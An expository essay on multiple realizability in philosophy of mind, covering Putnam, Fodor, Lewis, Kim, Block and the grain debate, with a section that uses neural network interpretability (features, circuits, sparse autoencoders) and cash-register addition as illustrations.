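# Multiple realizability: when differently built systems are in the same state

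## Kinds, realizers and the parts of a neural network

Multiple realizability is the thesis that the same kind of state can have a different physical or computational make-up in different systems. Since the 1960s, philosophers have debated it mostly in relation to mental states such as pain and belief. It applies equally to the steps of a calculation, which are easier to inspect than pain.

When an old mechanical cash register adds 27 and 15, the units wheel turns past 9 and a tooth on it pushes the tens wheel forward one place. In an electronic register, a voltage rises in one circuit and changes what the next circuit does. A child doing the sum on paper writes a small 1 above the tens column. Most people would say that all three "carried the one". The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) remarked that the child may be using the same algorithm as the transistors in the electronic register, although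 the physical realization is quite different.

The state seems to be the same in all three because of what it does inside each system. It arises when the units column exceeds 9, and it raises the tens column by one. The material can't make it the same state, since the three share none. The final answer isn't enough either, because a machine that looked up 27 + 15 in a stored table would also give 42 without carrying anything. A general-purpose computer does carry, but it works in binary, where the same sum involves five carries, out of the columns worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The computer belongs with the child if the kind is "carrying", but not if it is "carrying a ten". So whether two systems are in the same state depends partly on grain, meaning how finely one sorts states into kinds.

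### Kinds and what realizes them

In *Types and Tokens*, Liebesman imagines leaving a note for a daughter that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note contains two words if we count types and four if we count tokens, which are the particular inscriptions. A register that carries three thousand times in a day produces three thousand tokens of one type. Everyone agrees that the wheel's carry and the transistor's carry are different tokens, but they dispute whether the two belong to one type.

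A kind is a class of things or states grouped together because generalizations hold for its members. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests thinking of kinds as whatever appears in the best explanations of a phenomenon. Water is a kind, but the objects on a particular desk are only a class, because nothing general follows from belonging to it.

A realizer is the lower-level state that makes up a higher-level state on a given occasion, such as the moving tooth or the raised voltage. Philosophers disagree about what realization is, but they agree that it takes more than correspondence. Endicott (2005) points out in *Multiple Realizability* that stars can be paired off with grains of sand, but the sand does not realize the stars.

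Membership in a functional kind depends on what a thing does, so its members can be built very differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives mousetraps and valve lifters as everyday examples. Carrying seems to be another.

Supervenience is the usual name for the way higher-level properties depend on lower-level ones. One set of properties supervenes on another when two things cannot differ in the first without differing in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule of pigment. The copy must have the same arrangement of colors and shapes, because that arrangement supervenes on the molecules. It need not have the same price or painter. Likewise, two registers that match atom for atom, in the same state, cannot differ in whether they are carrying.

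The dependence often does not hold in reverse, since two registers can both be carrying and differ in nearly every atom. Sometimes it does, as with the surface area and the volume of a perfect sphere, which supervene on each other. Supervenience therefore allows one state to have many realizers but does not guarantee that it has more than one.

Two theories of mind disagree about which kinds mental states belong to. The identity theory holds that experiences "just are brain processes, not merely correlated with brain processes" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory*), much as lightning is an electric discharge. In the type version of the theory, each type of mental state is one type of neural state. For example, pain might be the stimulation of certain nerve fibers wherever pain occurs.

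Functionalism holds that what makes a state a pain or a belief is the role it plays in the system, whatever its internal makeup. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple example in which pain is the state that tends to be caused by bodily injury and to produce anxiety, wincing, the belief that something is wrong with the body and the desire for the state to end. In 1967, Hilary Putnam used multiple realizability to argue for functionalism over the identity theory.

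### Actual, possible, and in any material whatever

Writers in this area easily run together three claims of very different strength.

A kind is multiply realized when it actually occurs with relevantly different realizers. Carrying is an example if the wheel and the transistor share it. Memory may be another, since humans use the hippocampus to remember and bees use structures called mushroom bodies.

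A property is multiply realizable if it could have more than one sort of realizer, whether or not it actually does. If every register ever built had been electronic, carrying would have had only one sort of realizer, but it would still have been multiply realizable as long as wheels could have done the job. In Endicott's formal version, a property F is variable in this way if there are two physical properties, G and H, each of which suffices for F without the other. F is *deeply* variable if, in addition, no single physical property K is, as a matter of law, present exactly when F is. This extra condition rules out cases where gears and transistors look different but have something physical in common.

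Substrate independence is a much stronger claim than multiple realization, because it says that a kind can be realized in any material. Multiple realization does not establish this. Jade, for example, can be either of two minerals, jadeite or nephrite, and Endicott notes that these are its only realizations. Granite cut and polished to look like jade is not jade. Functional kinds have limits too. People make mousetraps from wood, steel and glue, but nobody can make one from steam. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a framework for assessing whether AI systems are conscious, likewise warns that evidence that different implementations can fill a role is not by itself evidence that any material could.

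### Marr's three levels

Marr used the cash register to separate three questions about any device that processes information. The first is what the device computes, and why. A cash register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, and returning an item cancels its price. The second is how the device does it, which means choosing a representation for the numbers and an algorithm that works on it. Arabic numerals suit the method of adding from right to left and carrying, while Roman numerals make multiplication difficult. The third is what hardware carries out the algorithm. One of Marr's examples is a computer built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set for children, which ran a standard unbeatable algorithm for tic-tac-toe.

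(Marr called the top level "computational theory". The name causes confusion, because many later writers use "computational" for the level of algorithms.)

Chandaria and colleagues restate the three levels as successive groupings of states. Take a very large set $S_{\text{impl}}$, in which each member specifies every physical detail of a system. A map $g$ sends each member to the algorithm it runs, and a second map $h$ sends each algorithm to the function it computes:

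$$S_{\text{impl}} \xrightarrow{\;g\;} S_{\text{alg}} \xrightarrow{\;h\;} S_{\text{comp}}$$

Both maps are many-to-one. For the machines above, $g$ groups the mechanical and electronic registers under "decimal addition with carrying" and puts the binary computer in a different group. Then $h$ groups all three machines under "addition", along with the machine that looks sums up in a table.

This picture implies supervenience, since a map gives one output for each input, so two identical physical states cannot run different algorithms. It also implies multiple realizability, but only in a thin sense, as Chandaria and colleagues acknowledge, because any coarse description groups together things that a finer one separates. Cash registers, for example, could be grouped by the color of their casing. The existence of a many-to-one map does not show that its groups are kinds, and most of the difficulty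 in the subject lies in determining whether they are.

The levels are also not fully independent. Marr observed that hardware favors some algorithms over others. Connections are easy to add in a brain because they grow individually and in three dimensions, and they outnumber nerve cells by about ten thousand to one. The digital computers of Marr's day had about as many connections as gates, which favored carrying out steps one after another.

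### Inside a neural network

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. In the simplest design, each layer multiplies a list of numbers by other numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. The resulting list goes on to the next layer. The list that a layer produces for a given input is the network's activation at that layer, written as a vector $\mathbf{x}$, and a "neuron" is a single position in the list. Language models also have attention heads, components that move information from one place in a text to another.

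Training sets a network's weights by starting from random values and adjusting them in small steps until the outputs improve. A number called the seed fixes the random choices, so two runs that differ only in their seed can end with different weights and still perform the same task. The question of multiple realizability then arises above the level of hardware. The same weights can run on different chips, but people who study networks seldom care which. The realizers they compare are patterns of weights and activations, which are already computational.

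A feature, in the sense that matters most here, is a property of the input that a network represents. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) trace how ideas about features changed. Early work on image classifiers suggested that single neurons stood for things like "red" or "vertical edge". Researchers later found neurons that responded to several unrelated properties, and many now think that a feature corresponds to a *direction* in the space of activations. If $\mathbf{d}$ is a vector of length one pointing in that direction, the dot product $\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ measures how far the activation $\mathbf{x}$ extends along it. In a space with many dimensions, the number of directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another can far exceed the number of dimensions, so a layer could represent more features than it has neurons,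 which is called superposition.

Williams and colleagues also complain, fairly, that people use "feature" both for the direction and for the property it represents. They call the direction the vehicle and the property the content. The distinction matters when comparing networks, because two networks could represent the same content, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, with quite different vehicles.

A circuit is the part of a network that produces a given behavior, such as addition. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces the circuit that Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, uses on 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99. In layer 21, one neuron tracks the last digit of the answer and another tracks whether the answer is odd or even. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) examines much smaller networks, with about ten million weights,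 trained specially for arithmetic. These networks have a direction for the carry, although it becomes hard to separate from the rest when the numbers are long. The paper does not claim that large language models add in the same way, and it notes evidence that they use different, hybrid circuits.

Researchers test such claims by intervening on the network. In ablation, they remove a component or feature, for instance by setting its activation to zero, and see what changes. This can mislead when components are redundant, because the others still perform the function after one is removed. For this reason, the ablation maps in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* at first undercounted parts that matter only as a group.

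Patching copies an activation from one run of a network into another. Suppose the network computes 27 + 15, which needs a carry, and then 21 + 15, which doesn't. If copying one activation from the first run into the second changes the answer from 36 to 46, that activation very probably held the carry and nothing else about the first sum. Causal abstraction, a formal account of when a simple model correctly describes a complicated one, relies on matched interventions like this.

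To patch or ablate a feature one first has to find it, and a common tool for that is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a small second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. In slightly simplified notation, theirs computes

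$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + b_i), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

The left-hand equation is the encoder. For each of $F$ candidate features it takes a weighted sum of the entries of $\mathbf{x}$, adds a constant $b_i$, and replaces any negative result with zero (that is all ReLU does). The number $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this input. The right-hand equation is the decoder. It multiplies each feature's direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ by that strength, adds everything up with a constant vector $\mathbf{c}$, and gets $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, an approximation of the original activation. Training minimizes the average of

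$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\| .$$

The first term penalizes bad reconstructions, and the second penalizes using many features at once, with $\lambda$ setting how heavily. The second term includes the length of $\mathbf{d}_i$ because training could otherwise lower the penalty without using fewer features, by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $\mathbf{d}_i$ to match. A variant that *Position* (2025) describes drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest strengths, setting the rest to zero.

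Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one piece of text about the length of a word. One feature in the largest SAE responds to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, though the SAE's training data contained only text. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so they missed up to 35%. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of ten million pieces of text. The researchers chose $F$ and $\lambda$ before training, so the grain at which an SAE sorts a network's states is partly their decision.

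## The argument from multiple realizability and its reductionist replies

Hilary Putnam first published the argument in 1967, and most people now read it in a reprint, *The nature of mental states* (1975). The usual reconstruction has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some mental kinds have different physical kinds as realizers.
2. A kind that has different physical kinds as realizers is not identical to any one of them.
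3. So some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

The argument is valid if "different" in the first premise means what Endicott calls deep variability, where no single physical kind is present exactly when hunger is. If hunger were identical to some physical kind K, all hungry creatures would have K, and no others would. So if hungry mammals are in one physical state and hungry octopuses are in another, neither state can be K. But unless the variability is deep, K could still be some further physical state that all hungry creatures share and no others have.

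Putnam supported the first premise with an argument about plausibility, not with experiments. An identity theorist has to find a physical-chemical state that can occur in the brain of a mammal, a reptile and an octopus, but not in any creature incapable of pain. Since the theory is supposed to state a law of nature, the same state must also occur in any extraterrestrial that feels pain. Putnam admitted that such a state might exist. He noted that the eyes of octopuses and mammals have nearly identical structures even though they evolved from different kinds of cells, so evolution might conceivably produce the same pain state everywhere. He called this an ambitious hypothesis. Identity theorists also made the claim about every psychological state, so a single counterexample would refute the theory, and he thought it overwhelmingly probable that hunger in mammals and octopuses would provide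 one.

He had a further reason, based on how people identify mental states. Nobody would call an animal thirsty unless it tended to seek out drink and stop once it had drunk enough. Similar behavior of this kind in two animals is some evidence that their states are organized alike, but much weaker evidence that the physical details match.

Putnam therefore proposed that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. He modeled an organism as a probabilistic automaton, which is a table that gives the probability of each next state and each movement for every combination of internal state and sensory input. The table does not specify what the states are made of. The argument above removes a rival to this proposal but does not prove it. Putnam defended functionalism separately, as the more plausible empirical hypothesis.

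Ned Block and Jerry Fodor added to the evidence in 1972. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they appealed to the brain's ability to reassign its parts to new work, to the theory that all neurons start with the same potential, and to the likelihood of artificial intelligence.

### From psychology to every science above physics

In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) extended the argument to economics, biology and every other science except basic physics. He argued against the view that all of these must eventually reduce to physics.

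A reduction that works makes the target clearer. Millikan (2021), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, gives the example of a cook who knows that baking soda bubbles when mixed with something sour. Chemists identify baking soda with NaHCO₃, sourness with hydrogen ions and the gas in the bubbles with CO₂, and the cook's rule then follows from chemistry. In Fodor's notation, the law to be reduced is

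$$S_1x \rightarrow S_2x ,$$

which we can read as "situations of kind $S_1$ bring about situations of kind $S_2$". Two bridge laws connect its terms to physical ones, and a physical law connects those to each other:

$$S_1x \leftrightarrow P_1x, \qquad S_2x \leftrightarrow P_2x, \qquad P_1x \rightarrow P_2x .$$

Substituting $S_1$ for $P_1$ and $S_2$ for $P_2$ in the physical law gives back the original law.

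Now take Gresham's law, the principle in economics that bad money drives out good. It concerns monetary exchanges, and people have made these with strings of wampum, with dollar bills and by signing checks. No physical kind seems to cover all three, so the bridge has to be a disjunction, a list joined by "or":

$$S_1x \leftrightarrow P_1x \lor P_2x \lor \dots \lor P_nx .$$

Since bridge laws are meant to be laws, the list must also include every possible monetary system. Fodor allowed that a single physical kind might happen to match the whole list, but said this would be "an accident on a cosmic scale".

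Fodor's objection to the list itself depends on his notion of a kind, which is roughly a class that figures in the laws of some science. If every item on the list for $S_1$ leads, by a physical law, to some item on the corresponding list for $S_2$, it follows logically that whatever satisfies the first list brings about something on the second. Fodor denied that this generalization is a law, because joining two laws with "or" does not produce a third. For example, it is a law that sunlight on green plants causes them to make carbohydrates, and it is a law that friction causes heat, but it isn't a law that sunlight-or-friction causes carbohydrates-or-heat.

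(Fodor conceded that he was explaining kinds by laws and laws by kinds, and that he did not know how to break out of the circle. Critics later pressed him on exactly this.)

His version has the advantage of explaining why laws outside physics have exceptions. If $S_1$ has many realizers, one of them may not lead to any realizer of $S_2$. Gresham's law would then fail even though no physical law did. An economist could remove the exceptions by treating each physical type of money as a separate kind, but could then say nothing about money in general.

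Fodor accepted that money and minds are physical. He held token physicalism, the view that each particular event is a physical event, but thought philosophers had confused it with the much stronger claim that each *kind* of event is a physical kind.

Zenon Pylyshyn made a related point about method in 1984, in an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. A pedestrian in the United States sees a car accident, runs into a phone booth and dials a 9 and then a 1. Almost anyone can predict that the next digit will be 1. The prediction relies on a generalization about what people do when they see an emergency, know the emergency number and intend to get help. A physiologist could trace the path from this pedestrian's eyes to the dialing finger. But people differ in how they learn the number, find out about accidents and dial, and each combination has its own physiological explanation.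 Someone who had only those explanations, even all of them, would still not have the generalization.

### Variation within one person

An identity theorist can easily answer comparisons between people and octopuses by treating human pain and octopus pain separately, so anti-reductionists came to emphasize variation within a single individual. Block argued in 1978 that if psychologists narrowed their kinds until each had only one neural realizer, the kinds would be too narrow for almost any generalization. Endicott supported this in 1993 with facts about neural plasticity. After injury or disease, a brain area that served one task can take over another, and ordinary sensory experience keeps refining the wiring. Block (1996) adds in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* that different people's brains are known to implement some capacities, including reading, differently.

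Terence Horgan took the idea furthest. "Multiple realizability might well begin at home", he wrote in 1993, by which he meant that a single human brain, at a single moment, might have several quite different ways of realizing the same belief. He was explicit that nobody knew whether this was so. If it is, the conclusion is stronger than Putnam's, because then even the psychology of one person does not reduce kind by kind to that person's neuroscience. (Whether a capacity that returns after brain damage is really the same capacity is disputed, and so is the first premise generally.)

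### Lewis on what "pain" refers to

David Lewis replied to Putnam in 1969, in a review of the book that contained Putnam's paper. Lewis accepted that pain has different realizers but denied that this refutes the identity theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his reply with a lottery. The claims that there is only one winning number, that it is 03, and that it is 61 can all be true if there is one winning number per week and the two numbers won in different weeks. Likewise, pain can be one state in humans and another in mollusks, as long as there is only one for each type of nervous system.

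The reasoning behind this is clearer in Lewis (1994), in *Reduction of Mind*. He thought that everyday psychology associates each mental state with a causal role, and that the name of the state refers to whatever occupies the role. The identity then follows from an analysis of the concept and a scientific discovery:

- Pain is the occupant of the pain role.
- Neural state P is the occupant of the pain role.
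- Therefore pain is neural state P.

Analyzing the concept of pain does not by itself settle which state occupies the role. The concept allows the occupant to be a pattern of currents on a silicon chip or the behavior of an enormous collection of beer cans, though Lewis thought that we know enough to rule those out in our own case. Pain's identity with the state that occupies the role is also contingent, since another state could have occupied it, just as another number could have won the lottery. Lewis and Putnam agreed that the role was important, but for Putnam, to be in pain is to be in a state with that role, whereas Lewis identified pain with the particular state that fills it.

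Lewis tested his view on two imaginary characters. The Martian has a state with all the usual causes and effects of pain, but its physical basis is the inflation of cavities in his feet. The madman is a human who feels pain, but with unusual causes and effects. *Mad, Martian, but not mad Martian pain* (2004) explains why simple theories can't accommodate both. A theory that defines pain as any state with the usual causes and effects excludes the madman, while one that defines it as the state that has those causes and effects in humans excludes the Martian.

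Lewis wanted to count both the madman and the Martian as in pain. He proposed that a creature is in pain if it is in the state that occupies the pain role for the appropriate population. A population is more appropriate if it is ours, if the creature belongs to it, if the creature is not exceptional within it, and if it is a natural group such as a species. The Martian is in pain because his foot cavities are inflated, and that state plays the pain role among Martians. The madman is in pain because his brain is in the state that plays the role in most human beings, though not in him.

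These considerations can conflict, most obviously for a mad Martian, and Lewis could only say that some outweigh others. A deeper worry is that whether the madman is in pain now depends partly on how other people are built. In the last paragraph of the original paper, reprinted with a *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983), Lewis insisted that being pain and feeling painful are the same thing, so he could not reply that he was only discussing the word "pain". It seems to follow that whether the madman's state hurts also depends on how other people are built.

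Anti-reductionists also have a more general complaint. Block asked what the pains of dogs and people have in common that makes them all pains. Identifying pain with one physical state in dogs and another in people doesn't answer this. Lewis can say that both states occupy the same role, but then the role seems to be the kind psychologists wanted. Endicott adds that psychologists need kinds general enough to describe what different species share, and that variation within one individual would keep narrowing the domain over which any identity holds.

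### Kim, local reduction and jade

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, turned Lewis's idea into an account of reduction. In place of one bridge law for pain, Kim suggested many, each restricted to a type of physical structure S:

$$S \rightarrow (M \leftrightarrow P) .$$

Kim argued that in any system of type S, mental state M occurs exactly when physical state P does. He imagined someone designing a system with a given psychology. The designer has to control both when each mental state occurs and when it does not, so a physical condition that merely suffices for M is not enough. With enough laws of this form, human psychology reduces to human neurobiology, and Martian psychology to the physical workings of Martians. Kim called these local reductions and thought they were the normal case throughout science.

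Kim was not very worried about variation within a species or within one individual's life. Neuroscientists evidently expect people to be similar enough that searching for common mechanisms is worthwhile. If they were wrong, the structure types would become narrower, perhaps so narrow that studying them was pointless, but each person's psychology would still reduce to that person's neurobiology. This reply answers the claim that reduction is impossible, but it concedes Block's earlier point that reduction might leave psychologists with almost no generalizations.

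Kim did not think that was much of a loss, because he doubted that the generalizations were any good. He compared them to generalizations about jade, which is sometimes jadeite and sometimes nephrite. Suppose people have examined millions of pieces of jade and found all of them green. That seems to be excellent evidence that the next piece will be green, until someone rechecks the records and discovers that every piece was jadeite. According to Kim, the evidence then supports "jadeite is green" but has no bearing on nephrite, because "jade is green" is two generalizations and only the one about jadeite has been tested.

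Philosophers call a property projectible if finding a feature in some of the things that have the property gives us reason to expect the feature in the next one. Block restates Kim's general argument with a medical example. Suppose 50,000 people with arthritis have taken ibuprofen and it has helped all of them. They all also have the property of having arthritis or lupus. If that property were projectible, these results would be evidence that ibuprofen helps people who have arthritis or lupus. This claim implies that ibuprofen helps people with lupus, so we would have evidence about lupus without examining any lupus patients.

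Some disjunctions don't have this defect. Every emerald is either an African emerald or a non-African emerald, and we can still generalize about emeralds because the two groups are alike in the ways that matter. The problem arises when the things a disjunction groups together are too dissimilar.

Kim then turned to pain. Let $N_h$, $N_r$ and $N_m$ be its realizers in humans, reptiles and Martians, and suppose that there are no others. As a matter of law, a creature is in pain exactly when it has $N_h \lor N_r \lor N_m$. Fodor held that a list like this is too mixed to be a kind. But if pain and the list always go together by law, it is hard to see how one of them could support inductions when the other doesn't. Suppose that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. They do so because of how human brains are wired, and Martian brains are wired differently, so Kim saw no reason to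 expect the same of Martians. He concluded that psychology has no single subject matter. There is a theory of human pain and a theory of reptile pain, just as there is a theory of jadeite and a theory of nephrite. (Kim had a second argument for this, about whether a mental kind has any causal powers beyond those of its realizers.)

Kim's comparison of pain with jade is a serious problem for Fodor, who wanted to treat pain as a kind without treating the list of its realizers as one. Fodor replied that the list for jade is closed, since only jadeite and nephrite could be jade, whereas the list for pain is open to realizers that nobody has built yet. Block thought that this helped Kim, if anything, because an open-ended list seems an even worse basis for induction.

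Block answered that the realizers of pain or thought are less varied than Kim and Fodor both assumed. The laws of nature limit the ways of making something that fits a given description. Block calls this the Disney Principle, because teacups can think in Disney films, but anything that thinks in the real world needs more structure than a teacup has. Natural selection, learning and deliberate design then push very different systems toward the few ways that work. Creatures in the same mental state might therefore have more in common than the role that defines that state.

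Block's best example comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard. An animal that has learned to respond to one stimulus will also respond to similar ones, and Shepard found that the probability of this falls off roughly exponentially with the distance between the stimuli in a psychological space:

$$g(d) \approx e^{-kd} .$$

Here $d$ is the distance and $k$ sets how quickly the response fades. The pattern held for pigeons seeing colors and for people hearing Morse code. Shepard also showed that, under simple assumptions about an animal's needs and surroundings, a well-designed animal would follow this curve. That gives us a reason to expect the same curve in other evolved creatures, whatever they are made of.

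Other facts about the mind do not generalize to differently built creatures. During the Second World War, some American pilots in unpressurized planes felt the pain of old dental work again as their sinuses expanded. This is probably a quirk of human wiring, and we would be surprised to find it in Martians. So pain supports inductions about some properties but hardly any about others. Block concluded that being a kind is relative to the properties being considered and comes in degrees. He even thought that a million green pieces of jadeite give us *some* reason to expect green nephrite, since there can't be many ways of making a stone that looks and works like jade.

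Block's answer seems right but limited, and he acknowledged that nobody knows how strong the constraints are. On his view, there can be a science of perception as it has evolved, but there is no reason to believe in a science of all possible perceivers, which Fodor and Putnam may have wanted.

### Temperature, and the value of general explanations

In 1967 Putnam used temperature to defend the identity theory against a bad objection. He pointed out that temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy even though a person can know that a stove is hot without having heard of molecules. Reductionists later used the same example against him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Patricia Churchland, Clifford Hooker and Berent Enç noted that scientists can reduce a quantity that has many realizers. The reduction of thermodynamics to the physics of particles is a textbook success, although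 temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy only in gases. In a solid, where the molecules can only vibrate in place, temperature is a somewhat different quantity. It is different again in a plasma, and even a vacuum, which contains no molecules, can have a temperature.

John Bickle (1998) observed that even a single sample of gas can have the same temperature in indefinitely many ways. For example, two molecules with energies of 1 and 3 units have the same mean energy as two molecules with 2 units each. So the kind of variation Horgan had in mind does not rule out reduction either.

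Endicott answers that the arrangements of the gas share a physical property, the mean energy, so the variation is shallow. By contrast, some computers move charge through silicon and others send light through optical channels, and nobody can identify a physical condition that is present exactly when a given computation is. This reply defeats Bickle's example, but it is less effective against the comparison of gases, solids and vacuums.

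But that comparison also poses a problem for Kim. Heat flows from the hotter body to the colder one whether the bodies are gases or solids, and a physicist who has confirmed this for gases has some reason to expect it of solids. If temperature has different realizers in gases and solids, then a kind with different realizers can support inductions.

Elliott Sober (1999) questioned a different assumption, that a more general explanation is a better one. Putnam had asked why a rigid round peg one inch across won't go through a square hole whose diagonal is one inch. The sides of the hole are only about 0.7 inches long, which explains the failure whether the peg is metal, wood or glass. A description of the particles would explain only one peg and one board. But, as Block notes, it would also explain why they are rigid, and what happens if the peg crumbles or the board splits. Sober held that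 scientists want depth as well as breadth, and that no objective rule ranks one above the other.

Sober also argued that anyone who believes in multiple realizability already believes that lower-level physical properties determine the higher-level ones. He thought this committed them to the view that every physical effect has a physical cause, which gives physics a completeness that no other science has. He called the result "reductionism of a sort". Fodor could accept most of this, since he granted in 1974 that every event in economics or psychology also falls under physical laws. And if no rule favors breadth in explanation, the same is true of depth, so Pylyshyn's generalization about emergency calls is still worth having.

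### Which conclusions survive

If the first premise is true, pain is not the same neural state in every species. Lewis and Kim both gave up that identity claim and replaced it with many narrower ones. The only way to keep a single physical kind is to identify pain with the whole disjunction of its realizers. Putnam said in 1967 that this move "does not have to be taken seriously". Kim took it seriously enough to offer it to anyone comfortable with disjunctive kinds, but his own jade argument makes such a kind look useless to science.

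Whether multiple realizability rules out reduction depends on what "reduction" means. Robert Richardson pointed out in 1979 that Ernest Nagel's account of reduction, which Fodor was attacking, only requires lower-level conditions that are sufficient for the higher-level ones, not necessary for them, so a kind with several realizers can still be reduced. Block describes a case in which one mechanism explains every human instance of a psychological law and another explains every Martian instance. Somebody who knew both mechanisms would have reduced the law in one sense, but not in another, since no uniform explanation covers both. Block found it uninteresting whether we call this reduction, which seems fair. The argument does show that explaining every instance of a law is different from finding one physical explanation for all of them.

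Of the argument's conclusions, the independence of psychology from neuroscience has the least support. In its strongest form, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, this independence means that cognitive scientists neither can nor should look to neuroscience for guidance. That doesn't follow from the premises. A state with different realizers in people and octopuses may have much the same realizer in people and macaques, and researchers do learn about human vision by studying macaques. Even where realizers differ, Fodor expected their details to explain the exceptions to psychological laws.

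Fodor defended a more modest claim. He thought we would still need psychology even if neurons were large and easy to see, because psychological generalizations are not about the kinds that neurologists recognize. Loewer (2009), in *Why is there anything except physics?*, finds that Fodor wavers over whether psychology's independence from neurology is a fact about the world or about what we can know.

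Putnam later used the argument against functionalism. By 1988 he held that mental kinds vary in their computational as well as their physical make-up, so two systems can share a belief without being in the same computational state. If "computational" replaces "physical" in the original premises, it follows that some mental kinds are not computational kinds.

Kim notes that if a functionalist defines a mental state by its place in a complete psychological theory, then humans and Martians share no mental states unless the same complete theory is true of both. The functionalist can respond by loosening the definition until it fits both species, much as replacing "carrying a ten" with "carrying" makes the description fit binary addition as well as decimal. But an identity theorist can loosen the physical kinds in the same way, and might then find one that humans and octopuses share.

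## What counts as the same function performed in different ways

If an identity theorist may broaden physical kinds until humans and octopuses share one, we can ask why philosophers sorted them so finely. Bechtel and Mundale, in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1997) and a longer paper of the same name (1999), argued that philosophers had no good reason to sort brain states finely while sorting mental states coarsely, and that multiple realization followed from this mismatch.

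Putnam used hunger as an example. A hungry octopus and a hungry person are in the same mental state if hunger means only looking for food, but they look for different foods, in different ways and under different conditions. If we ignore those differences but count every difference between their brains, we are bound to find one mental state with two neural ones. Bechtel and Mundale thought that this apparent multiple realization would disappear if we described psychology and brains at the same grain, or level of detail. At a coarse grain, activity in corresponding brain areas would count as the same across species, just as hunger does. At a fine grain, a difference between brains would usually accompany a difference in psychology.

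They based this on how neuroscientists work. Neuroscientists rarely discuss the total physical-chemical state of a brain. They discuss activity in particular parts, which they often identify by comparing species. Korbinian Brodmann, whose 1909 map divides the human cortex into 47 areas, studied 55 species and gave the same number to areas he thought corresponded. Researchers who scan human brains average the results over many people, and patterns still show up in the averages, which suggests that the brains have a lot in common.

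Kenneth Aizawa, who defends multiple realization, doubts that the charge is clear on the neural side. Pain, mammalian pain and human pain form a series in which each item is a kind of the one before. In *What is “the grain problem”?*, Aizawa asked for a similar series of brain states. The brain, the visual cortex and one area within it don't form such a series, because the later items are parts of a brain, not kinds of brain. One commenter proposed a series of processes instead: neural processing after the retina, then such processing in one visual pathway, then in one area on that pathway. Aizawa thought this made some sense, but it gives us no way to include octopuses, which the original claim also covered.

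Even with a clear notion of grain, a finer description does not guarantee a single realizer. Aizawa, in *Specificity and Multiple Realization*, points out that there are fewer ways to build a V8 engine with exactly 350 horsepower than to build any V8 engine, but still many, with different cylinders, compression ratios and fuels. In the discussion that followed, the philosopher Carl Gillett added that human teeth and some metal fillings have exactly the same hardness, 380 kg/mm². The atoms in a filling and the molecules in enamel produce that hardness in different ways.

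Research on memory shows how hard it can be to choose a matching grain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Bickle argued in 2003 that fruit flies, sea slugs and mice all turn short-term memories into long-term ones through the same chain of molecular signals inside their neurons. When experimenters altered one protein in the chain, the resulting animals could form short-term memories but not long-term ones. Aizawa replied that the proteins, and the DNA that codes for them, vary between species. So the brains have different circuits but the same signaling chain, and the molecules in that chain differ. The rule that both sides should have the same grain doesn't determine which of these levels to compare with memory.

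Lawrence Shapiro, though himself a critic of multiple realization, pointed out in 2008 that the evidence from brain maps also has a gap. Bechtel and Mundale compared brain areas that different species inherited from a common ancestor, so we would expect those areas to work alike. A better test would be to look for different brains that produce similar abilities.

The charge therefore works better as a demand for reasons than as a disproof, and Weiskopf accepts that demand in *The functional unity of special science kinds*. A coarse psychological kind can correspond to several neural kinds even when those are also coarse, so a one-to-many match is not in itself suspect. But a philosopher who claims one needs an independent reason for each of the two classifications. Weiskopf finds such a reason in research practice. Scientists who know what a group of cells does often list several mechanisms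 that could do it and then rule them out one at a time, which only makes sense if what the cells do and how they do it are separate questions.

### Shapiro's corkscrews

In 2000 Shapiro had asked the more basic question of what it would take for two things to do the same job in different ways. His example was the corkscrew. Two corkscrews that differ only in color do not count as different realizations, since color makes no difference to pulling corks. Shapiro took the same view of two waiter's corkscrews, one steel and one aluminum, because the difference in metal does not affect how they pull corks.

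A waiter's corkscrew and a winged one are more promising, because they have different mechanisms. Shapiro thought that such cases lead to a dilemma. Either the realizers share the properties that enable them to do the job, or they don't. If they do, there is really only one realization. If they don't, the realizers belong to different kinds, and hardly any laws will be true of both. We can say that every mousetrap can catch mice, or that camera eyes and compound eyes both let animals see, but Shapiro called such generalizations "numbingly dull". Without better ones, there is little point in treating mousetraps or eyes as a kind. (Kim had reached a similar conclusion by way of jade.)

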